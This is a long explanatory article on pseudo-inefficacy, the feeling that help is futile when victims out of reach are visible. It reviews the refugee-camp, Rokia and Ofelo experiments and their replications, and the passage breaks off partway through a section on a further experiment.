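# Pseudo-inefficacy: how a feeling of futility affects action on global threats

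## What pseudo-inefficacy means

Pseudo-inefficacy is a false sense that one's help is ineffective, which arises from awareness of people one cannot help. The term comes from psychological research on charitable giving. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes an online experiment in which some participants saw photographs of seven children. One of them, Ofelo, faced starvation and needed food at once. The other six faced illness from water-borne diseases and needed clean water and medicine. A donor could help Ofelo by giving money to a trusted aid organisation but could do nothing for the six, "for whom aid may not be available". Other participants saw only a single child in need. Participants who had seen the six children expected to feel less good about donating than those who had seen only one child.

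A gift to Ofelo does the same good in either case. The philosopher Peter Singer asks readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a small child is drowning, and nearly everyone agrees that they would wade in. Västfjäll and colleagues add a second child, drowning farther off and beyond reach, and ask whether seeing that child should make anyone less willing to rescue the near one. It should not. Sorrow for the far child is appropriate, and it is irrational only to treat that sorrow as a reason against rescuing the near one.

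Daniel Västfjäll of Linköping University in Sweden proposed the idea with Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga of the University of Oregon. Their papers spell the word without a hyphen. The idea contains two easily confused claims, that people feel less good about helping and that they help less. In an earlier manuscript, *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2014) predicted both, with donations falling as the good feeling fell. They even suggested that Oskar Schindler, the factory owner who sheltered 1,100 Jewish workers from the Nazis, might not have protected them had he thought sooner about the people he was leaving out. The published paper is more careful, and its closing summary uses the term only for the weakened feeling. Mayorga (2019) defines it in much the same way in *An Introspection Intervention for Perceived Inefficacy in Charitable Giving*.

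The evidence for the two claims differs a good deal. Most of the published experiments measured only feelings, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how feelings affect giving in this setting. Feeling worse need not lead people to give less. Someone upset about the six children might give more to Ofelo in order to feel better, as some participants in the 2014 manuscript reported doing. The drop in feeling is also uncertain, since Mayorga's own later test did not reproduce it.

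### Efficacy, warm glow and shares

Perceived efficacy is a person's belief that an action will produce the intended result. Psychologists call this belief collective efficacy when it is about what a group can do. The American writer Loren Eiseley told a story about meeting a man on a beach who was throwing stranded starfish back into the sea. Eiseley objected that one man could never make a difference when there were thousands of starfish on miles of beach. The man threw another and answered that it made a difference for this one. They disagreed about the goal, not the facts, and anyone whose goal is to clear the beach will find the effort hopeless. Eiseley's objection is an example of drop-in-the-bucket thinking, which means judging a contribution by its share of the whole problem instead of by what it achieves.

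Warm glow is the good feeling that people expect or get from helping, such as a blood donor's satisfaction after giving blood. The economist James Andreoni argued in 1990 that people give partly for this feeling, not only because others need help. His argument links the two halves of pseudo-inefficacy, because if people give partly for the feeling, anything that spoils it leaves them with less reason to give.

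Affect could explain how unreachable children spoil the good feeling about helping one child. *The Affect Heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2002) defines affect as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person feels, consciously or not. For example, a photograph of a shark gives most viewers a brief bad feeling before they have had any thought about sharks. Affect lets people compare things that have no common unit, but they tend to average their feelings when they should add them. Christopher Hsee and colleagues asked people to price sets of dinnerware. People who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces offered more than people who saw only a larger set, which contained the same 24, some more intact pieces and some broken ones. The broken pieces lowered the price even though they didn't make the intact ones any less useful. When people saw both sets side by side, they offered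 more for the larger one. Västfjäll and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with Ofelo, where the good feeling about feeding one child is weakened by blending with the bad feeling about six others.

The last borrowed idea is proportion dominance, a preference for saving a larger share of those at risk over a larger number. Participants in a study by Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein rated a programme that saved two lives a year more highly when four people were at risk than when 1,700 were. Västfjäll and colleagues also cite an experiment on airport safety, in which a measure that would save 98% of 150 lives won more support than one that would save 150 lives. Even a measure that would save only 85% of the 150 won more support. Few people know whether 150 lives is a lot for a safety measure to save, but 98% is clearly close to the maximum.

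In those studies, the people left unsaved were part of the problem the programme was meant to solve, so a participant could justify giving them some weight. The Ofelo request removes that justification by stating that the six cannot be helped, and Västfjäll and colleagues call their effect new because of this difference. The distinction is less clear than they suggest. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013), which Västfjäll co-wrote, includes victims beyond help in its description of proportion dominance itself.

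### A fast form and a slow form

In the 2014 manuscript, Västfjäll and colleagues distinguish two forms of pseudo-inefficacy, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The fast form occurs when there are few victims and they have names and faces. A bad feeling, perhaps sadness, arises almost at once, without reasoning, and weakens the good feeling of helping. In the slow form, which involves large numbers of victims, a potential donor learns that millions are hungry, works out or pictures how little one gift would change, and despairs.

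The name suits the slow form better, because there the donor falsely believes the gift would be useless, when it would still feed someone. The fast form need not involve any belief about efficacy. Västfjäll and colleagues deny that drop-in-the-bucket thinking explains it. They point out that the effect appears even when donors can help half the children or more, and they report that unpleasant pictures with no children in them also lowered warm glow. The fast form therefore looks more like mood spilling over than a judgement that helping is useless.

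The published paper uses only the fast label, and its experiments never included more than six children who could not be helped. It leaves open whether large numbers of anonymous victims would discourage people in the same way. This is a serious gap for global threats, because climate change endangers millions of people, most of whom no donor will ever see in a photograph. If pseudo-inefficacy holds back action on the climate, it is therefore probably the slow form.

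### Numbing, single victims and real inefficacy

Psychophysical numbing is the tendency to value a fixed number of lives less as the number at risk grows. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, compares it to eyesight: a faint light that one can see in a dark room disappears in a bright one, and in the same way hardly anyone feels a difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, took the idea from measurements of the senses, in which perceived size often follows a power law:

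perceived size = k × (actual size)^β

Here k is a constant and β is typically less than one. With β at 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Their own example concerns two rescue efforts that each save a thousand people. One cuts the deaths in a tragedy from 2,000 to 1,000, and the other cuts them from 99,000 to 98,000. If felt loss followed the same curve, with β at 0.5 and k at 1, the first effort would reduce it by about 13 units (√2,000 − √1,000) and the second by about 1.6.

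Numbing is a loss of sensitivity in which each further life saved adds less than the one before, but still adds something. In the Ofelo request, the number of children saved stays at one, and the explanation is a bad feeling about the other six, which numbing does not require. With large numbers, numbing and pseudo-inefficacy are much harder to tell apart. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found weaker support for an aid programme when the refugee camp it served was larger, though it would save the same number of people, and they attributed this to numbing. Västfjäll and colleagues later interpreted the same result as slow pseudo-inefficacy. Both accounts predict the result, so choosing between them would require knowing whether the participants thought the aid was futile.

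Pseudo-inefficacy also differs from the singularity effect, which is the preference for a single identified victim. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, found that people offered considerably more to a lone victim when they had identifying details, but that such details about the members of a group made essentially no difference. That comparison varies who would benefit from the gift, whereas a donor to Ofelo helps only him, whether or not six other children appear on the page. The effects may still overlap, because adding six children means Ofelo no longer appears as a lone victim, which could explain part of the lost warm glow. The singularity effect is itself in doubt, because Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of the original studies with 1,835 Americans and found no sign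 of it.

Inefficacy is real when a contribution makes little or no difference to the outcome. A donor who pays for food that cannot reach a besieged town is right to think the gift is futile. An experimenter can rule this out by telling participants that the aid will work. Outside the laboratory, donors don't get that assurance, and their feeling of futility may be correct.

### From charity to global threats

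Slovic and Västfjäll expected pseudo-inefficacy to affect decisions well beyond charity. *The Arithmetic of Compassion*, their outline of a project for the US National Science Foundation that ran from 2014 to 2017, calls the problem central to many personal and societal decisions, such as those about acting on climate change and other threats to human health and the environment.

In the 2014 manuscript, Västfjäll and colleagues had already applied the idea to a government. They ended with Syria, whose civil war was entering its fourth year. An official close to President Barack Obama had defended inaction by saying that the United States could not fix the country. Västfjäll and colleagues replied that it could still protect millions of people there. They granted that intervention carried legitimate risks, including the deaths of soldiers and aid workers, but thought pseudo-inefficacy also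 played a part. The official's remark resembles the slow form. But an administration that had decided to stay out for other reasons could have said the same thing to justify its decision, and the manuscript offers no evidence of what the officials felt.

The reasoning of the charity studies cannot be applied to climate change as directly as Quist applies it in *Cognitive Bias Prevents Us from Tackling Climate Change*. Quist argues that people feel their own actions do not matter because the problem is so large, but that the actions do matter because they add up. A meal helps a hungry child whatever other donors do, whereas the benefit of burning less fuel is spread thinly across the world. Psychology cannot determine the size of that benefit, which depends on the physics of the climate and on how other people respond.

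A case of pseudo-inefficacy therefore has to meet three conditions: acting would bring a real benefit, people feel that acting is futile, and that feeling changes what they do. The request to help Ofelo, though clear, fully meets only the first, because its wording guaranteed the benefit. A rating of warm glow is only indirect evidence of a sense of futility, and people may have held back because of the cost, out of distrust, or because the matter never crossed their minds. The experiment cannot show whether a sense of futility changed what people did, since the researchers asked for a rating and never for a donation.

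## Two earlier studies: a refugee camp and a hungry girl

The idea of a slow form of pseudo-inefficacy, in which the size of a problem makes helping seem pointless, draws on two studies that are older than the term. Paul Slovic co-wrote both. In one, students judged plans to bring clean water to refugee camps of different sizes. In the other, people on a university campus had just earned five dollars and decided how much of it to give to a hungry girl in Mali. Other researchers have since repeated both studies but did not reproduce some of the best-known results.

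### The refugee camps

By the summer of 1994, more than a million people had fled the war in Rwanda into neighbouring Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where cholera killed many of them. That summer, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students on an economics statistics course to imagine they were officials of a small developing country considering four programmes. One would repair the country's roads and another would reduce unemployment. The other two would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. All four programmes cost about the same. The 4,500 refugees were 41% of the smaller camp and 1.8% of the larger one.

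The students saw the programmes in pairs and marked how strongly they preferred one or the other. Each camp appeared once with the roads and once with the jobs, but never with the other camp. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favour the refugees, the small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and both averages are close to indifference.

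At the end, the researchers asked directly whether it was better to save the lives in the smaller or the larger camp. About 44% of the students chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger. Nearly all the students had just confirmed that the two programmes would save the same number of people.

There could be good reasons to prefer the smaller camp. A little water might start a riot in a huge and desperate crowd, or people there might soon catch the disease again. Few students seem to have reasoned this way. Only one mentioned riots. Seven mentioned reinfection, and several of those used it to argue for the larger camp.

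A follow-up with 162 students at the University of Oregon left out the roads and the jobs. These students read about a small country that could send a plane carrying a water purifier, which would keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. They then judged eight scenarios, each giving the size of the camp and the percentage of its need for clean water met before and after the plane arrived. The plane would keep the same number of people alive in every scenario. It would raise that percentage by 45 percentage points in a camp of 11,000 (for example, from 5% to 50%) and by two points in a camp of 250,000 (for example, from 5% to 7%).

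The students rated the benefit of sending the plane at 6.46 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would have sent it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp, because that belief gave them a sensible reason to prefer the small camps.

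The scenarios also varied the purifier's reliability. On half the pages, it had only a 60% chance of working, which lowered the expected number of people kept alive from 1,500 a day to 900, but the average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size changed the ratings more than five times as much, even though it made no difference to the number kept alive.

Students also rated the plane a little higher when other countries had already met much of a camp's need. They preferred going from 93% to 95% over going from 5% to 7%, although this hardly affected whether they would send the plane. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used the same comparison to argue against the riot and reinfection explanations. Both dangers would be greatest in a large camp with almost no clean water, but students marked down aid to large camps just as much when the camps already had nearly all the water they needed.

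These students saw less benefit in helping a large camp, but most did not treat the help as useless. Even when the plane would meet only 2% of the need, they usually thought it worth sending, and their average rating was slightly above the middle of the scale. The researchers did not ask students who declined to send it whether they thought the aid was futile or too expensive for a small country.

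In a third study, 165 Oregon students played the head of a charitable foundation. Three medical institutions each wanted $10 million for a new treatment. The diseases they would treat killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. The students stated the smallest number of lives each treatment would have to save to deserve the money. About 65% demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, and they were willing to fund treatments that saved far fewer people, with a median answer of 100.

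The same students then ranked three treatments whose results they knew. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000, another 15,000 of the 160,000, and the last 20,000 of the 290,000. The treatments were ranked by number of lives saved by 60% of the students, and strictly by share by only 16%. At least 41 students must have required more lives saved for the bigger diseases in the first task and then ranked by number in the second. Judging by share is evidently not a fixed principle for these students. They relied on it when they had to name a figure with little to go on, and many abandoned it when they could see the numbers of lives side by side.

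### Rokia and the millions

Participants in the camp studies gave up nothing of their own. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) examined real donations. An experimenter approached people sitting alone on a campus in Pennsylvania and paid each $5, in one-dollar bills, for completing a short survey about technological products. Along with the money, they received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. They decided in private, and the charity received whatever they gave.

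The experiment that matters most for pseudo-inefficacy had 159 participants and three versions of the letter. One group saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was desperately poor and faced severe hunger, and read that any money they gave would go to her. A second group read only statistics: food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi, more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately, and millions more were in trouble in Zambia and Angola. A third group read both about Rokia and the statistics.

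| What people read | Mean gift, out of $5 |
|---|---|
| Rokia only | $2.38 |
| Statistics only | $1.14 |
| Rokia and statistics | $1.43 |

Adding the statistics lowered the average gift to Rokia by 40%, to an amount that did not differ reliably from what people gave when they had never heard of her.

Small and colleagues had predicted the drop because they expected the statistics to remind donors of the many victims who would get no help. That explanation is close to the later idea of pseudo-inefficacy, and the study involved real money. But the letter was less clear than the request to help Ofelo. It did not state that the other victims were beyond help, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether helping Rokia was the best use of the money. It was even somewhat unclear where the money would go. In their first experiment, which used the same appeals, the researchers told everyone that gifts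 would relieve the food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, but Mali is in West Africa. They also never asked participants how much good they thought a gift would do.

Small and colleagues preferred a different explanation, in which Rokia's picture arouses sympathy and statistics make people think more analytically, which weakens that sympathy without producing new concern for the millions. If so, anything that makes people think more analytically should reduce gifts to Rokia, even if it has nothing to do with the scale of hunger.

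They tested this in two experiments. In the first, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and attracted more than $700,000 in donations. Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. After the lesson, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. Its wording may have hinted that people give too much to individuals, so in the second experiment, with 99 people, half read that people react less strongly to statistics. The change made no reliable difference.

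In the other test, 165 people first filled out a questionnaire that seemed unrelated to charity. Some solved arithmetic problems, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". People who had written about their feelings gave Rokia $2.34 on average, and no other group averaged more than $1.54. Solving arithmetic problems does not make hunger in Africa look any larger, so a sense of futility cannot easily explain why people who had done so gave Rokia less.

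This argument has two weaknesses. First, the first experiment included five questions about how upset, sympathetic and morally responsible people felt, and the answers did not differ reliably between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. If sympathy produced the larger gifts, the answers should have differed. Second, arithmetic may reduce gifts to Rokia, but that does not show that the statistics reduced them in the same way. Small and colleagues accepted that the statistics might also have worked by making people think of so many victims that one girl seemed like a drop in the bucket.

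### Why the size of the problem might matter

Besides psychophysical numbing, the explanation that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues preferred, researchers have offered several more specific accounts.

One explanation is that a share is easier to judge than a number. Slovic's airport-safety experiment partly supports this. Different people rated each version of the measure from 0 to 20. Saving 150 lives averaged 10.4, while saving 98%, 95%, 90% and 85% of 150 lives averaged 13.6, 12.9, 11.7 and 10.9. Only the 98% and 95% versions scored reliably higher than the plain "150 lives", so the result for 85% is weak evidence.

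*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes an even simpler demonstration, in which the outcomes are identical. People are more willing to help when they can save 100% of 100 victims than when they can save 100 victims but aren't told the total.

On this account, comparisons should weaken the influence of shares, because a number is easier to judge beside another number. Erlandsson cites an experiment on polar bears in which people who saw a single appeal offered no more to save 200 bears than to save 100, while people who saw both appeals offered almost twice as much for the 200. The foundation study fits this pattern, since most students ranked by number when they saw all three treatments together. The water-plane study looks like an exception, because each student judged all eight scenarios and still strongly favoured the small camps. However,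 the share remained easier to see than the number, since the percentages appeared on every page and the figure of 1,500 lives appeared in the introduction.

Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, proposed that how people value saving lives depends largely on whether they picture those at risk as a single group or as separate individuals. People who picture a group want to save as large a share of it as possible, so saving 2% seems like very little to them, while people who picture individuals consider how many are saved.

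To test the idea, they gave 30 students choices between saving more lives and saving a larger share of those at risk. In one choice, a limited supply of antibiotics could save either 15 of 175 people exposed to anthrax in one city or 14 of 17 in another. Small figures representing everyone at risk moved onto a computer screen. Half the students saw each figure follow its own path, while the other half saw the figures enter together in formation. In both versions, the figures finished in identical rows, and those who would be saved turned from grey to colour. The students rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly preferring the larger number) to 1 (strongly preferring the larger share). Students who saw the figures enter together averaged 0.56, and the others averaged 0.34.

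Bartels and Burnett then asked 50 other students which choice was morally obligatory and which was forbidden. They scored the answers from −100 to +100, with positive scores favouring the larger share. Students who saw the figures move as a group averaged about 9, and those who saw them move separately averaged about −13. The way the figures moved had the strongest effect on students who said that the issue was closely tied to their core moral convictions.

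Everyone saw the same numbers on the screen, so neither poor arithmetic nor a general numbness to large numbers can explain why the movement mattered. This is good evidence that how people picture a group can influence their choices, but weaker evidence about how much this matters outside the laboratory. The samples were small, and choosing to save 14 of 17 people rather than 15 of 175 means saving only one fewer person. In an earlier experiment by Bartels, nearly half the participants preferred saving 225 of 300 people to saving 230 of 920, a difference of five lives. People might care much less about the proportion saved if favoring it meant losing a thousand more lives.

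Bartels and Burnett also connected their results to what the philosopher Peter Unger called "futility thinking", the tendency to feel less obliged to save a few lives when they are part of a very large number in danger. Unger thought this was one reason people feel obliged to rescue a child from a pond but not to send money for famine relief. The child in the pond is the only one in danger, so one rescue solves the whole problem.

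Earlier research by Erlandsson and colleagues suggests that people do believe helping a small share of those in need does little good. The researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through something in between. They concluded that people are more willing to support a project that reaches a larger share of those in need because the help seems more effective. By contrast, researchers usually attribute the preference for identified victims to the stronger emotions that a name and a face arouse.

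Of these explanations, Erlandsson's is the most relevant to pseudo-inefficacy because it involves a belief about whether helping works. It suggests that the students judging the refugee camps may have responded mainly to how useful the aid seemed, while the donors reading about Rokia responded mainly to sympathy. Mediation analysis cannot fully establish whether perceived usefulness affects the decision to help, because people who have already decided not to help may play down its usefulness to justify their decision, and the statistics would look much the same.

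Erlandsson's explanation is also compatible with the others. The help could seem useless both because a small percentage is easy to recognise as small and because picturing the victims as a group draws attention to that percentage.

### Repeating the studies

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two camp studies with a total of 4,799 people recruited online in the United States and Britain. They ran the four-programme study three times and the water-plane study twice. The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, which is roughly the proportion of the variation in people's answers that camp size accounts for once the other factors in the experiment are set aside. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not show the direction of an effect, so the last column gives the direction.

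| Study | Effect size (90% interval) | Camp that people favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Four programmes, original | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.28) | Small |
| First repeat | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) | Large |
| Second repeat | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.26) | Large |
| Third repeat | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.17) | Large |
| Water plane, original | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.62) | Small |
| First repeat | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | Small |
| Second repeat | 0.24 (0.21 to 0.27) | Small |

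All three attempts to replicate the four-programme study failed. Participants preferred to help the larger camp, a preference that Ziano and colleagues call "psychophysical sensitization". The water-plane result was replicated both times, although in one of the repeats the effect was less than half its original size.

Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the split, including the way people compared the programmes, their political views, how much they knew, and a tendency to put their own country first. Another possible reason lies in the study materials. In the four-programme study, the two refugee programmes differed only in the size of the camp, and readers had to work out the shares for themselves. When the alternative was better roads, a camp of 250,000 people may have looked like the more serious emergency. In the water-plane study, the percentages were on every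 page. If this explains the split, people are discouraged by seeing how small a part of a huge problem their help would solve, rather than by the size of the problem itself.

Erlandsson's ten experiments, with 9,187 participants, give some independent evidence that the share of people helped matters. They covered seven features of a request for help, such as the patients' age and whether they were named. Two of the experiments compared a medical project that could help 6 out of 6 patients with one that could help 6 out of 100. Erlandsson found that, of the seven features, the share of patients rescued was the easiest to judge when people saw only one project.

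The Rokia study has fared worse. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated it with hypothetical gifts and found no sign that people give more to an identified victim. The record for *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure, with an effect size of 0.000 and a 95% interval with an upper limit of 0.003. In the original three-letter experiment, the choice of letter had an effect size of 0.07, more than twenty times that upper limit.

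Using hypothetical gifts could hide a difference between the letters, because anyone can be generous with imaginary money, whereas a person holding five one-dollar bills has to part with some of them. But other research also suggests that the effect is very small or absent. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results from 22 experiments found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave, which accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. Majumder and colleagues point out that one of the largest studies it included, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of only 0.004.

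Maier and colleagues also reanalysed that collection of experiments and found moderate evidence of publication bias, which occurs when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that do not. After correcting for it, they estimated the correlation at 0.002. The results were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

This weakens the case for pseudo-inefficacy as well. Adding the statistics lowered gifts to Rokia from an unusually high level, and the drop would probably be smaller if her picture does not normally raise that much. The fall from $2.38 to $1.43 was in real donations, but it comes from one experiment with 159 people on one campus, and FORRT lists no successful replication.

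There is stronger evidence that shares influence people's judgements. People tend to see less benefit in saving the same number of lives when a small percentage is plainly visible, and the large repeats of the water-plane study confirm this. The slow form of pseudo-inefficacy also requires people to conclude that the help is nearly useless and to hold back for that reason. Erlandsson's mediation result offers some support for a link between how useful help seems and how willing people are to give it. But the students in the original water-plane study still thought the aid worth sending more often than not, even when it would meet only one-fiftieth of a camp's need.

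## The experiments with children out of reach

Participants in the refugee-camp and Rokia studies could reasonably take the remaining victims into account. Västfjäll and colleagues tried to rule this out in seven experiments with small groups of children. In most of them, participants read exactly which children a gift would and would not reach.

### One child, or one of two

The first experiment used the procedure from the Rokia study with 94 students at Göteborg University in Sweden, who each received 70 kronor. Forty-three read about one child, either Rokia or a nine-year-old boy called Moussa. The other 51 saw both children and read that their money would go to one or the other.

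Students who saw one child gave an average of 26.5 kronor out of 70, and those who saw two gave 20.2. Those who saw two also felt less good about donating, averaging 3.1 on a scale from −1 to +5, compared with 3.7 for those who saw one.

Västfjäll and colleagues believe the students who saw both children were thinking about the one who would miss out, but there are other possible explanations. These students did not know which child would get the money, and uncertainty is unpleasant in itself. They never read that the other child was out of reach. They also saw two children instead of one, so a preference for single victims would produce the same result.

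The students also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely their gift was to make a real difference. The averages were 2.4 for one child and 2.1 for two. This gap fell short of statistical reliability (p = 0.08), and Västfjäll and colleagues treat it as no more than a trend. But it was nearly as large as the other two. A common way to compare effects is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Here d is about 0.4 for the chance of making a difference and 0.5 for both the gifts and the feelings. (These values, like the other values of d below, are new calculations from the published statistics, not results that the researchers reported.)

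The students may therefore have given less because they felt less good about giving, because they doubted that the gift would help, or both. Surprisingly for research on a false sense of inefficacy, none of the other six experiments included a question about efficacy. Mayorga describes a 2019 meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues in which larger numbers of victims lowered both warm glow and the impact people expected their help to have, though the effects were fairly small.

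It is also unclear whether the students gave real money. The experimenter told them to put any donation in an envelope, but the researchers describe their measure as willingness to donate, which students indicated by circling an amount on the questionnaire. The researchers later call these donations "hypothetical". They also report that the results suggest a strong correlation between donations and good feelings, but they do not give its size.

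This uncertainty matters because no other experiment in the paper measured giving. The 2014 manuscript included two more donation experiments, but Västfjäll and colleagues left them out of the published version. They rely largely on other research to connect warm glow with giving. In that research, people's reported feelings and the activity in their facial muscles and the brain's reward circuits predicted how much they were willing to help.

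### Nayani and six faded photographs

The next experiment tested whether uncertainty could explain the result. 104 students at the same university rated their feelings but did not say how much they would give. Some saw only a girl called Nayani and read that she would probably die without their help. Others saw Nayani in colour beside six children in faded black and white, and read that she was the one they could help. A third group saw all seven children in colour and read that they could help one of them, without learning which.

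| Average rating, from 0 to 7 | Nayani alone | Seven children, Nayani in reach | Seven children, one unspecified child in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Positive feelings | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Compassion | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Pointing out Nayani did not restore the good feeling, which suggests that uncertainty was not the whole problem. All three ratings were lower than for Nayani alone and no higher than when students did not know which child they would help.

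The wording of the request may have contributed. Students who were shown seven children first read that all seven would probably die without "your help", and then that they could help only one. That comes close to making the reader responsible for six deaths, so a warm feeling afterwards seems unlikely. Västfjäll and colleagues had a different concern, that fading the six portraits might have weakened people's reactions to them.

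The gap in warm glow between Nayani alone and Nayani with the six others was large (d of about 0.76). It shrank considerably when the researchers changed the photographs and wording and recruited a larger, more varied group of people.

### Ofelo and the six others

The experiment with Ofelo had 543 participants from across the United States, with an average age of 38. They recalled a time when doing something good had given them a warm glow. They then rated the glow they would expect from donating, on a scale of 0 (none) to 100 (very strong).

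The request had five versions, with one or two children in reach and none, one or six out of reach. Each participant rated one version first and then the other four in varying orders. The researchers could therefore compare different people's first ratings (between-subjects) and each person's ratings of all five versions (within-subjects).

| Children in the request | Average first rating (different people) | Average rating when the same people saw all versions |
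|---|---|---|
| One in reach, none out of reach | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| One in reach, one out of reach | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| One in reach, six out of reach | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| Two in reach, none out of reach | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Two in reach, one out of reach | 60.4 | 51.4 |

First ratings fell steadily as more children were out of reach. Västfjäll and colleagues mark the three averages for one child in reach as reliably different from one another, but their own figures do not support this. Individual ratings varied enormously, with standard deviations of more than 30 points. Dividing the differences by the pooled standard deviations gives:

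six children out of reach: d = (54.9 − 47.1) / 32.8 ≈ 0.24

one child out of reach: d = (54.9 − 50.8) / 32.1 ≈ 0.13

Both effects are small. A randomly chosen person who saw Ofelo alone would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw him with the six others only about 57% of the time.

A simple t-test shows whether differences of this size could easily arise by chance. It divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, the amount by which such a difference typically varies from sample to sample. For groups of this size, researchers usually call a difference reliable if the result is above about 1.97. Here it is about 1.86 for six children out of reach and 0.97 for one. The result for six children would pass a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall, but the result for one would not. The 95% interval for the effect of the six children runs from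 a rise of half a point to a fall of 16 points, so these ratings are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

The researchers also ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain. They report a significant result across the five versions. Repeating the calculation with the published figures gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, the conventional limit. (The published group sizes add up to 513, not 543, and the degrees of freedom reported for the test do not fit five groups.)

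Even this borderline result depends partly on the versions with two children in reach, where adding one out of reach raised the average instead of lowering it. The average went from 55.8 to 60.4, the highest in the experiment. Without the two-child versions, the p-value is about 0.17. Västfjäll and colleagues correctly describe the 4.6-point rise as non-significant, but they mark the 4.1-point fall with one child in reach as significant. The evidence for the two changes is equally weak, with t-values of 0.96 and 0.97.

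None of this proves that the effect is absent, because the experiment could easily have missed a real effect as small as 0.24. The researchers would have needed about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the two groups in question had 137 and 110.

### When the same people see every version

The within-subjects results are considerably stronger. Some people use the top of a 100-point scale and others the bottom, and comparing ratings from the same person removes this variation. Among the 502 people in this analysis, warm glow fell from 53.6 with no child out of reach to 49.6 with one and 45.4 with six. Here, a child out of reach also lowered the warm glow from helping two children, from 53.7 to 51.4. The researchers report that all these falls are statistically reliable.

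The falls of 4.0 and 8.2 points for one child in reach are also almost the same size as those in the first ratings, 4.1 and 7.8. This makes it less likely that the earlier pattern was only noise, though the two sets of results are not independent because they come from the same people. For two children in reach, one comparison shows a fall and the other a rise.

Västfjäll and colleagues ran two more studies in which every participant saw every version. In the first, 143 students in a classroom at the University of Oregon answered with voting handsets, choosing one of five bands on the 100-point scale. The second used the same method with 48 students at computers in a laboratory. Both groups rated four requests in the same order. They could help six children but not a seventh, then two but not a third, then one but not a second, and finally one child presented alone.

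Warm glow fell over the first three requests, as the number of children in reach dropped from six to one. It then rose sharply to its highest level for the child alone. In the laboratory study, the difference between the last two requests was statistically reliable. The researchers could not test the classroom result because the handsets did not record which student gave which answer.

The researchers regard these results as evidence that the effect is robust. In earlier research, people who judged two options side by side often noticed and corrected inconsistencies. The students had just rated a request to help one child when another was out of reach, and could see that the last request also involved helping one child, but they still rated it higher.

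This reasoning has some merit, but seeing every version can also create differences. Someone who has rated Ofelo alone and then sees him with six other children can tell what has changed, and may assume that the researchers expect a different answer. In the two Oregon studies, the request showing the child alone also always came last, after three requests that each left someone out, so it may have felt like a relief. Showing the requests in different orders would have helped to rule this out.

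There may also be no error to correct, because the participants were predicting how they would feel, not judging what a gift was worth. A person could be right to expect to feel worse after seeing six sick children and still believe that feeding Ofelo does just as much good.

Västfjäll and colleagues also use the Oregon results to distinguish pseudo-inefficacy from psychophysical numbing, in which the total value rises more and more slowly but never falls. The students expected less warm glow from helping six children when a seventh was out of reach than from helping one child alone, a drop that numbing would not produce. However, they never rated a request to help six children with nobody left out, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the child out of reach and how much from a preference for a single victim.

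### Shapes and sharks

In the earlier experiments, showing children out of reach also put more pictures on the page, which might have drawn attention away from the child in reach. To test this, the researchers ran an online survey of 148 Göteborg students. One group saw a child alone, a second saw the child with six others who were out of reach, and a third saw the child with six plain shapes. If extra pictures were enough to lower warm glow, the shapes should have lowered it too.

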